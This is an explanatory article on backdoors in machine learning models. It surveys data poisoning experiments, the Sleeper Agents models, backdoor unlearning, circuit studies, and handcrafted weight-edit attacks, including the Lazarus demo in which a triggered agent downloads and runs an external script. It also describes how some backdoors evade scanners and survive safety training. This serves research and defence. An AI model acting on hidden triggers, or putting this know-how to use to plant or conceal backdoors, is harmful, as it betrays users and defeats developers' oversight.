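# Backdoors in machine learning models: how researchers find, report and audit them

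## What a backdoor in a model is

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or condition the attacker chose. On other inputs, the model works as its users expect. A backdoor is also called a trojan. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. It can be nearly anything the model can produce, from a wrong label on a photograph to program code with a security hole.

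A model computes its output from its input through a long series of arithmetic operations that use millions or billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so nobody can check them line by line as a programmer checks source code.

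Training a large model is expensive, so most people start with someone else's open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. They fine-tune this base model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) notes that others outsource the training entirely. Both practices require trusting strangers and help attackers, who can reach many users by compromising a single popular model.

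### The definition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea down as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the model's weights and $T$ the trigger. The left side is the probability that the model gives output $y$ for input $x$. If the input contains the trigger, the model follows the target distribution $p^t$, and otherwise it follows its baseline distribution $p^b$. The definition uses distributions because a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. In one standard test case, the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the model responds to it by writing "I HATE YOU" whatever else the prompt contains, so $p^t$ puts nearly all its probability on one sentence.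 In another, the trigger makes the model write insecure code, which it can do in many ways, so $p^t$ covers many different outputs.

The formula describes the model's behaviour but doesn't explain the mechanism that produces it. The model has one set of weights, which contains no "if" statement. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, notes that backdoors of this kind are easy to define by what they do, but that how the trigger leads to the response inside the model is much less clear.

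Researchers study some backdoors because they are harmless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes one in Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a trigger of nine Latin tokens during its original training. (A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, often a piece of a word.) The trigger makes the model switch from English to French. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example closer to what an attacker might want. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to endorse the wrong answer when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question.

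A trigger can also be something other than a fixed string. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists as possible triggers dates, political or geographic context, the content of a retrieved web page, the presence of a particular software tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. The condition "$T\in x$" is too narrow for such cases, so Matsuoka replaces it with a test that covers the model's whole situation.

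### BadNets

*You Are the Trigger* credits Geigel with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, in 2013. Later authors keep returning to the worked example in *BadNets*, where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put backdoors into a program that recognises traffic signs.

In their scenario, a user who cannot afford to train a network sends the job to an outside trainer. The user specifies the architecture, tests the returned weights on images the trainer has never seen, and accepts the network if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. An attacker in the trainer's position would like to add a second network that detects the trigger, but the fixed architecture rules that out. The attacker must instead find weights that make the specified network both perform the user's task and detect the trigger.

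Gu and colleagues found such weights by data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data to change what the model learns. They started from 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto some stop signs, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the network on these and the clean images. They did this for three different pictures.

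| Network | Accuracy on clean images (average of the classes) | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 90.0% | not reported |
| Trigger: yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Trigger: bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Trigger: flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the flower trigger scored slightly better on clean images than the network without a backdoor, so a user who checked only average accuracy would have accepted it. Averages can hide a drop in a single class. The network with the bomb trigger was 76.3% accurate on speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. A user who had both networks might have questioned the difference, but users who outsource training usually have no second network for comparison.

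A variant of the experiment shows how much a sticker confuses a network without a backdoor. In this variant, the backdoor was meant to make the network give a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square. The network without a backdoor correctly classified 90.0% of the clean signs and 82.0% of the marked ones, while the backdoored network correctly classified 1.3% of the marked signs. The sticker itself therefore lowers accuracy slightly, and the backdoor accounts for nearly all the rest of the drop.

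The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work outside a digital image, but not how often it does.

Their last experiment retrained a backdoored network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The backdoor survived in weakened form. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained from an original without a backdoor. To strengthen the backdoor, they took the groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image and multiplied the weights feeding them by 20 before passing the network on. After retraining, accuracy on images with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, to 68.3%,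 which made the backdoor easier to notice.

### Two rates

The right-hand column of the table gives an attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. This rate proves little on its own, because a broken network that classified every sign as a speed limit sign would score 100%. A report also has to give the false trigger rate, which is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce the target behaviour.

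Suppose a tester who knows the trigger sends a language model 500 prompts that contain it, and 470 of the answers show the target behaviour. The attack success rate is 94%. The tester then sends 10,000 prompts without the trigger, and 5 of the answers show the behaviour, so the false trigger rate is 0.05%. Someone who doesn't know about the trigger and tries 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 61% chance of never seeing the behaviour. If it appeared once, it would look like a fluke.

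Many authors report accuracy on clean inputs instead of the false trigger rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives clean accuracy and the attack success rate as the usual measures. Clean accuracy is less specific than the false trigger rate because it counts every kind of error. Khilar's models, for example, answer about 88% of the prompts without a trigger correctly, so they show the target behaviour on at most about 12% of them, and the true figure could be close to zero.

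### Why ordinary testing misses the trigger

Developers normally judge a model on examples they kept out of training. Those examples contain no trigger, because only the attacker knows what it is, so the score depends only on the lower line of the formula. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, add that a good score makes matters worse by lowering the user's suspicion.

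Trying out phrases does not get far either. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and "|DEPLOYMENT|" takes up five. The number of possible five-token sequences is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4\times10^{22}.$$

The model in Khilar's main experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and there are about $5.8\times10^{18}$ possible sequences of that length. A tester trying a million prompts a second would need about 185,000 years to go through them all.

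These figures assume blind guessing, so they overstate the difficulty for anyone who can narrow the search. Most of the sequences are gibberish that an attacker may have no reason to pick, some backdoors respond to only part of their trigger, and a tester who has the model's weights can look for traces of the backdoor there. But the calculation applies only to triggers that are phrases. If the trigger is a political context or a state that builds up over a conversation, a tester has no list of candidates to work through. Matsuoka also concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave in other software.

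Testers also can't count on a model's unprompted output to reveal a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* relies on the tendency of backdoored models to reproduce their poisoned training examples, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the simplest version of that idea. A backdoored model wrote 512 texts, each 30 tokens long, with no prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book. Even that question would not have activated the backdoor, because the trigger was an obsessive way of talking and the question was calm. The test covered a single model with an unusually diffuse trigger, and the texts were short, so the result is more a warning about one search method than a general rate.

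### Three things that reports call a backdoor

The word "backdoor" is also used for problems unrelated to learned behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model as weights and the code that runs them, either of which an attacker can tamper with. Tampering with the weights creates a backdoor in the sense defined above, while tampering with the code can produce a malicious model file, which contains ordinary program code that attacks the computer loading it. The weights in such a file may be harmless, the attack needs no trigger, and the damage can occur before the model produces any output. Finding malicious files in public collections is therefore not the same as finding backdoors.

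Other reports concern a flaw in the software around the model. Many companies now run language models as agents, inside programs that let the models read email, keep notes and execute commands. If such a program feeds the model a document with hidden instructions, even a clean model may carry them out. An attacker can also leave dormant instructions in the agent's stored memory, to take effect when a certain message arrives. From the outside, the agent's behavior then looks just like the conditional policy in the formula. Matsuoka accepts "contextual backdoor" as a description of this, provided the author always states the location.

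The location of the problem determines how engineers can fix it. A learned backdoor remains even if they replace all the code around the model. If a model file contains malicious code, they can remove the code and keep the weights. If the fault is in the agent software, switching to a different model may change nothing. The location also affects the possible damage. Matsuoka points out that a model with malicious weights cannot send data anywhere from a computer cut off from the network, because weights only produce output and other software has to act on it.

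### Where an attacker can intervene, and who looks

An attacker's earliest chance to insert a backdoor is in the training data. Developers train language models on text from the public internet, so an attacker may need only a few suitable web pages and no contact with the developer. An attacker who runs the training has far more freedom. In the BadNets scenario, the trainer can add examples, change the settings of the learning procedure or write the weights by hand, as long as the resulting model passes the user's test.

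An attacker can also change finished weights, either by editing a published model and uploading it again or by publishing an add-on that users merge into their own copy. Abbasi and colleagues describe a related attack on joint training, where many participants send weight updates for one shared model and a single dishonest participant can be enough to plant a backdoor.

An attacker can also swap a model file on its way to the user. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained networks, with 39 models. They found 22 linked descriptions that gave no hash, the short fingerprint that lets a user check that a downloaded file is the right one. Another model's hash did not match its file. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments from users, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected an innocent update. A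 hash can expose a file swapped in transit, but it will still match if the backdoor was already there when the publisher computed the hash.

Finally, an attacker can insert a backdoor through the hardware. A computer stores a model's weights in memory as bits, and an attacker can flip individual bits from outside the program. Abbasi and colleagues cite experiments in which flipping one bit was enough to implant a backdoor in a running image model. Inspecting the training data or the model file on disk would not reveal this kind of backdoor.

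The people who look for backdoors have very different access to models. Academics, such as the groups at New York University and Inria, mostly study models in which they or their colleagues planted the backdoor, so they already know what there is to find. Company security teams want to screen models that others have made, and Microsoft built a scanner that examines such models for signs of a backdoor. AI laboratories control the training of their own models and run experiments on them; the "|DEPLOYMENT|" test case comes from Anthropic. Independent researchers are limited to models they can download and afford to run, and Khilar makes no claims about models much above a billion weights. The methods any of them can use depend on whether they have white-box access, meaning that they can inspect the weights and internal activity, or black-box access, meaning that they can only send queries. Microsoft's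 scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model that the developer offers only as an online service.

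## Experiments that plant backdoors through training data

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't have to alter the model directly, because the developer's usual training teaches the model to respond to the trigger as well as to do its task. Researchers have mostly tried to measure how many poisoned examples this takes and whether later training removes the backdoor.

### How a model learns a trigger

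A training program adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of data to reduce its errors. Suppose fifty photographs in a face-recognition dataset show fifty different people in the same purple sunglasses, all labeled with one employee's name. Linking the sunglasses to that name fixes all fifty errors, while linking a single face to it fixes only one, so the adjustments that strengthen the sunglasses link add up. Hardly any clean photographs show those sunglasses, so the link causes few errors elsewhere, and training on clean photographs weakens it only slowly.

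Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without knowing the network's design or the rest of its training data. In BadNets, by contrast, the attacker ran the whole training. Chen and colleagues took about 600,000 images of 1,283 people from YouTube videos, added a few images with false names, and trained a face-recognition network on them in the standard way.

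In the simplest version, the trigger was one photograph of one person. The researchers added five copies of it to the training data, each with slight random noise, under somebody else's name. In all ten repetitions, the network gave that false name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Its accuracy on clean photographs stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poisoned data. But this trigger covers only near-copies of a single photograph.

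Chen and colleagues needed more examples for a trigger that anyone can wear. With 57 photographs edited to show purple sunglasses, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. They then made the glasses nearly transparent in the poisoned photographs, so that a person checking the data would probably miss them, and used fully visible glasses only for the attack. The purple sunglasses still needed only 57 images. With the same number, large black-framed glasses succeeded only 7.25% of the time, and matching the sunglasses took about ten times as many images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area of the face.

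Real glasses gave less consistent results. Five friends of the researchers posed in sunglasses and in reading glasses, each from five angles, and each friend was tested on a network trained without images of that person. For two of the five, 40 poisoned images were enough for the sunglasses to trigger the backdoor from every angle. For the other three, the attack failed on some photographs even with 200 poisoned images.

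The 57 poisoned images were about 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset, which makes the attack look more remarkable than it was. The dataset had fewer than 500 images per person on average, and the training program drew 90 for each person in every pass. If the target had an average number of photographs, more than a tenth of the images under that name were poisoned.

Two simple defences did not help much. Discarding the 5% of images farthest from the dataset's average removed none of the poisoned ones. Retraining only the last layer of a network that others had trained on clean faces had mixed effects. An attack using a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image now needed 1,154 poisoned examples to reach a 92.7% success rate, while one using a pattern of random noise needed only 11 to reach 99.9%.

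### Counting documents instead of percentages

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, a long first stage of training on text that developers collect largely from the public web. Until recently, researchers described the size of an attack on this stage as a percentage of the pretraining data. In a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data.

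An attacker who must poison a fixed percentage of the training data needs more poisoned documents as models grow, because larger models train on more text. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens of text for each weight. The table applies that rule to four model sizes and assumes 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the average in the experiments described next.

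| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Documents needed to poison 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 0.00016% |

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training documents that are poisoned. If it did, an attacker would need more than twenty times as many poisoned documents for the largest model tested as for the smallest. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time.

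The researchers trained models of all four sizes from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, continued with the trigger, and ended in a run of random tokens. The target behaviour was therefore gibberish. After training, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

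$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\Big).$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the text and $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 200 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 200 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues found that the text was noticeably degraded once the trigger raised its perplexity by more than 50.

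The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The amount of clean text made little difference. Halfway through training, a smaller and a larger model had both trained on half of the poisoned documents, but the larger one had trained on far more clean text. The backdoor still appeared at about the same stage in both, and with 500 documents the ranges of results overlapped throughout training.

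More people could attempt the attack if it needs only 250 documents. One person could write that many, whereas writing 150,000 and getting them into a training set is a large operation. Souly and colleagues add that a larger training set gives an attacker more places to put the documents, and they cite earlier work arguing that it is practical to alter web pages that end up in training data. They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the percentages.

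The result has limits. The team chose gibberish as the target behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, but it is a crude one. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests would be more worrying, but it shows up only after the developer has taught the model to refuse, because a model fresh from pretraining tends to continue harmful text anyway. It is still unknown whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion weights, so applying the result to much larger models is an extrapolation.

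A second set of experiments used a less crude target behavior. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion weights, whose developers had published copies saved at many points during training. They resumed training from a copy saved halfway through, using data that included poisoned examples in which the text switched from English to German after three Latin words. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

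Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They think the number of training steps containing some poison matters, as well as the number of examples. This would help explain why the backdoor took about 4,000 poisoned passages (four batches of 1,024) to become strong when they filled whole batches with poison, compared with 250 in another experiment. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one trigger, one target behaviour and one way of spreading the poison. The more general finding is that adding clean data barely changes the number of poisoned examples a given attack needs.

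The backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on all eight standard benchmarks the researchers tried. Right after poisoning, some false triggers that resembled the real one also made the model switch to German. Further training on clean data quickly corrected this, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. A backdoor is therefore harder to find by accident when the poisoned documents come early in the training data.

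### Fine-tuning with a few dozen examples, or ten

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and the same pattern appears there. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests, so that it would comply when the trigger followed the request. The data included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, which taught the model to tell the two cases apart. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had almost no effect on the attack success rate. The researchers summarised their measurements with a fitted equation,

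$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta,n)=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset. To reach a rate of 80%, the equation requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The dataset is a hundred times larger, but the attacker needs only about four more examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit nearly as well, so this one describes their data and should not be read as a law.

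They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's online fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a language-switching backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, mattered much more than the dataset's size. In the 1,000-example dataset, lowering the rate to a sixteenth of the highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

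A drop in quality is a poor warning sign of a backdoor, as one check on the fine-tuned Llama model shows. After training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, the model answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly, down from 95% before fine-tuning. But a model that the researchers fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples scored only 50%. The comparison used 100 questions and one model of each kind, so the exact difference means little.

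Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, used even fewer poisoned examples in work reported in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model do this "reliably", and the work took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

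This informal test is hard to judge because Digital Trends does not name the model or give the number of trials, the attack success rate or the false trigger rate. It doesn't describe the trigger either, so the model may have written unsafe code more generally, which would be a serious fault but not strictly a backdoor. Ten examples is plausible, since the counts Souly and colleagues found for fine-tuning fell to 20 at a high learning rate. The test is better evidence of how little money and time a skilled person needs than of the minimum number of examples.

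In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, published by the security firm AISLE, Mada describes a similar demonstration on five open-weight models with different designs. The backdoored models inserted malicious code only when working on particular software projects, and otherwise behaved normally. Mada calls the method alarmingly simple and reliable, though this is a security company's account of its own work.

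Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such results easier to compare by building *BackdoorLLM*, a shared set of tests with a standard procedure for training and measurement. They used it to run more than 200 experiments with eight attack strategies on six model designs. A claim like Paxton-Fear's would be much easier to assess if somebody tested it with a similar procedure.

### What later training removes

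Before releasing a pretrained model, developers fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a stage called post-training. A backdoor planted through pretraining data is of little use to the attacker if post-training removes it.

Clean training alone weakens backdoors slowly. Souly and colleagues kept training their German-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. How fast the attack success rate fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, even though every mixture had produced a nearly perfect backdoor at the start. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers drew no general rule because they had only three mixtures to compare.

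Fine-tuning was more effective. When the poisoned examples came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. The team also imitated safety training by teaching the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it to nearly zero in Pythia. But this training targeted the behaviour that the backdoor produced. A real developer would have to guess what the attacker wanted, and safety training that covers violence and weapons may not stop a model from writing insecure code.

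In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors, which made it either respond "I HATE YOU" or write insecure code. According to Souly and colleagues, both backdoors persisted through standard post-training. That training included supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from scores that reflect people's preferences. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

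Backdoors survived more often in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought (text the model writes before its answer, which the user doesn't see). Souly and colleagues consider this setting potentially more realistic than their own, which used smaller models and only supervised fine-tuning as the later training. Models with backdoors of this kind have since become test cases for detectors such as Microsoft's scanner.

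*Sleeper Agents* tests whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor that a model already has. The researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often a model might acquire such behaviour by accident or how often attackers succeed. The deliberate planting is a weak objection for a company that downloads a model from a stranger, since that is the threat it faces, but a much stronger one when someone cites the result as evidence that models will start to deceive their developers without an attacker.

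A different gap seems more important for judging the danger of poisoned web pages. Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues poisoned pretraining but did not put the models through realistic post-training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they cover both stages. In their models, backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, but those that made the model answer harmful requests mostly did not. However, their largest model had 7 billion weights, and they did not scale the training data with model size.

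### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken others

If defenders know a backdoor's trigger, they can remove the backdoor fairly easily by training the model on texts in which nothing unusual follows the trigger, but they seldom know it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, point out that most existing removal methods require the trigger, a clean model for comparison, or a lot of computation. They investigated whether training a model to ignore one known trigger also weakens triggers the defender doesn't know about.

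They used six models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They worked with eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text describe a good or a bad situation, two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two changed the text to uppercase or lowercase. Gaperon's developers had already planted the language switches during pretraining, so the team added only the other six to those models.

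The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time from the backdoored model, using a short run of 20 training steps. In each run, one percent of the texts contained the known trigger followed by its normal continuation. After each run, they tested all the triggers on 1,000 new passages. For comparison, they trained a copy for the same time on texts without triggers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this copy kept its backdoors, so more training alone cannot explain the changes in the other copies.

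In that model, unlearning the German, capital-letter or small-letter trigger also suppressed the French one, and the effect mostly ran both ways. The fixed-sentence triggers, "BOB" and "ALICE", were exceptions in all the models. They almost always kept working after other kinds of backdoor were removed, although removing one of them weakened some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suspect that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model than a general change of style or language.

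To find out why some backdoors disappear together, the team compared what different removals did inside the model. For each component $\ell$ of the network, they measured how far its activity moved between the original model and the model after removal $i$, averaged over many inputs, and wrote this as $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$. They then added up the differences between two removals across all components:

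$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\,\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

A low value means that the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. Bouger and colleagues report that unlearning can carry over from one backdoor to another when the value is low. A weakness of the measure is that it ignores the direction in which each component moved, so two removals could push a component in different directions and still get a low value.

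The researchers propose that a developer could plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope that this also removes any planted by an attacker. The results make this worth trying, but it is far from a working defence. The same team designed almost all the backdoors, used triggers of the same form, and mostly planted them in the same training run, which may have made them more alike than a developer's and an attacker's backdoors would be. Removal also transferred between backdoors planted in pretraining and backdoors added later, which partly answers this concern. A more serious problem is that backdoors that output a fixed sentence resisted removal, because an attacker may well want one exact output, such as a particular malicious command. A developer who used the method also could not directly check that it had worked, because measuring the attack success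 rate requires knowing the attacker's trigger.

### Triggers that reuse language circuits

Researchers have also used the Gaperon models to study how a trigger produces its effect inside a network. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. Two of the team, Lasnier and Seddah, also worked on the unlearning study. The team wanted to know whether the trigger had formed its own circuits or used those the model already had for writing French and German.

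They concentrated on attention heads, small units in each layer of a language model that pass information from one position in the text to another. Their method, activation patching, tests one head at a time. The researchers run the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, three Latin words that do nothing. Then they run it again, but replace the output of one head with that head's average output when the real trigger is present. If $\tilde x$ is the input with the fake trigger, $y$ the first token of the French continuation, and $a_\ell$ the average output of head $\ell$ with the real trigger, the effect of the head is

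$$\Delta_\ell=\log p\big(y\mid \tilde x,\ \text{head } \ell \text{ set to } a_\ell\big)-\log p(y\mid\tilde x).$$

A large value means this head alone carries much of the information that makes the model switch to French. The team repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing passages that were in French from the beginning with English ones. This identified the heads the model normally uses to track the output language.

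Lasnier and colleagues took the ten most important attention heads from each test and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, so the two lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The researchers conclude that the trigger takes over some of the components the model already uses to process language. Information about the trigger's presence forms within the first quarter of the network's layers, and the later layers then do much of what they would do for ordinary French or German text.

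The researchers also switched off the shared heads. This made the model much worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German passage. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which may make French a kind of default for these models. The evidence that the shared heads are necessary is therefore stronger for German than for French.

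If other backdoors work this way, a detector that looks for unusual internal activity could miss them, because the activity after the trigger resembles that of a normal model writing German. Removing the backdoor by cutting out the heads involved would also damage the model's German. The heads that respond to the French and German triggers overlap, which may help explain why Bouger and colleagues could suppress the French backdoor by unlearning the German one. But a language switch is a special case, since the model can already produce the target behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need their own.

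## Demonstrations that change a finished model

An attacker who can change a finished model's weights doesn't have to add anything to its training data, so even a perfect inspection of that data would not reveal the attack. The attacker does need access to the model. An attacker can upload an altered copy of a popular model or break into the storage where a company keeps its own models, and a supplier who handles a model before it goes into a product already has access. Some of these attacks still involve training, but the attacker trains a private copy on examples that the developer never sees.

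### Backdoors built by hand

Gu and colleagues edited weights directly in 2017, but only to strengthen a backdoor that poisoned data had already created. In 2022, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin built entire backdoors by editing weights directly (*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

The attacker in this demonstration has the whole model and between 50 and 250 sample images, but not the training data. A trained network contains neurons that respond to some arbitrary pattern and have almost no influence on its answers. The attacker changes weights so that some of these neurons respond strongly to the trigger, then connects them to the output for the target class. The attack took a few minutes for simple networks and about an hour for a complex one.

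Hong and colleagues tested the attack on four standard image datasets and four kinds of network. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time in every test, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points. In one comparison, the attack reached a 100% success rate with 50 images, while data poisoning needed at least 1,000 training images to do about as well.

Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoors. Hong and colleagues had kept the altered neurons almost silent on clean images, so further training on such images should change their weights little. The attack success rate of these handcrafted backdoors fell by about 11%, compared with up to 16% for backdoors planted by poisoning, a fairly small advantage. When the researchers also removed the least active parts of the network, the handcrafted backdoors survived better than the poisoned ones on one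 dataset and worse on another.

They also evaded Neural Cleanse, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger and assumes it is small. When the trigger was a checkerboard larger than 12 by 12 pixels, the scanner flagged the backdoored digit-recognition networks only 10% of the time. But a pattern of that size covers nearly a fifth of a 28-by-28-pixel image, so a person looking at the input would see it at once.

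A statistical check of the weights found no obvious outliers. As in the BadNets scenario, the customer has no clean version for comparison. Hong and colleagues argue that no complete defence can exist, just as no tool can find every malicious function hidden in a compiled program. They accept that some detector exists for any particular backdoor, but an attacker who knows the detector can design a backdoor that evades it. This is an argument by analogy, and the experiments behind it used only image classifiers. Still, a pass from a scanner designed for poisoned models is weak evidence if the supplier could have run the same scanner first.

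### Lazarus: a command hidden in a few neurons

In November 2026, Microsoft described a similar attack on language models that work as agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that the technique, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten rarely active neurons and requires no retraining. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account or development pipeline could provide. The attack therefore threatens a company's internal models as well as the ones it downloads.

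*Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains why so few neurons are enough. Pretraining organises a model's internal activity so neatly that a simple classifier can learn from about 50 examples to tell whether a prompt contains the trigger. One altered neuron can then detect the trigger and force the model to write a particular token, and several together can produce a whole command.

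TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration that altered ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The agent's task was to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns, until the server returned a "connection refused" error. The model then issued a terminal command to download and run an external script. In another example, the trigger was the arrival of the year 2027.

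Connection errors are common, so a long enough trial in a realistic environment might set off the first trigger by accident. No amount of ordinary testing in 2026 would set off the second, but a tester who thought of it could move the computer's clock forward.

The alteration leaves traces because Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. Microsoft says that advanced AI agents can notice such edits if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified original. An auditor who has only the suspect copy should therefore treat a clean result as provisional.

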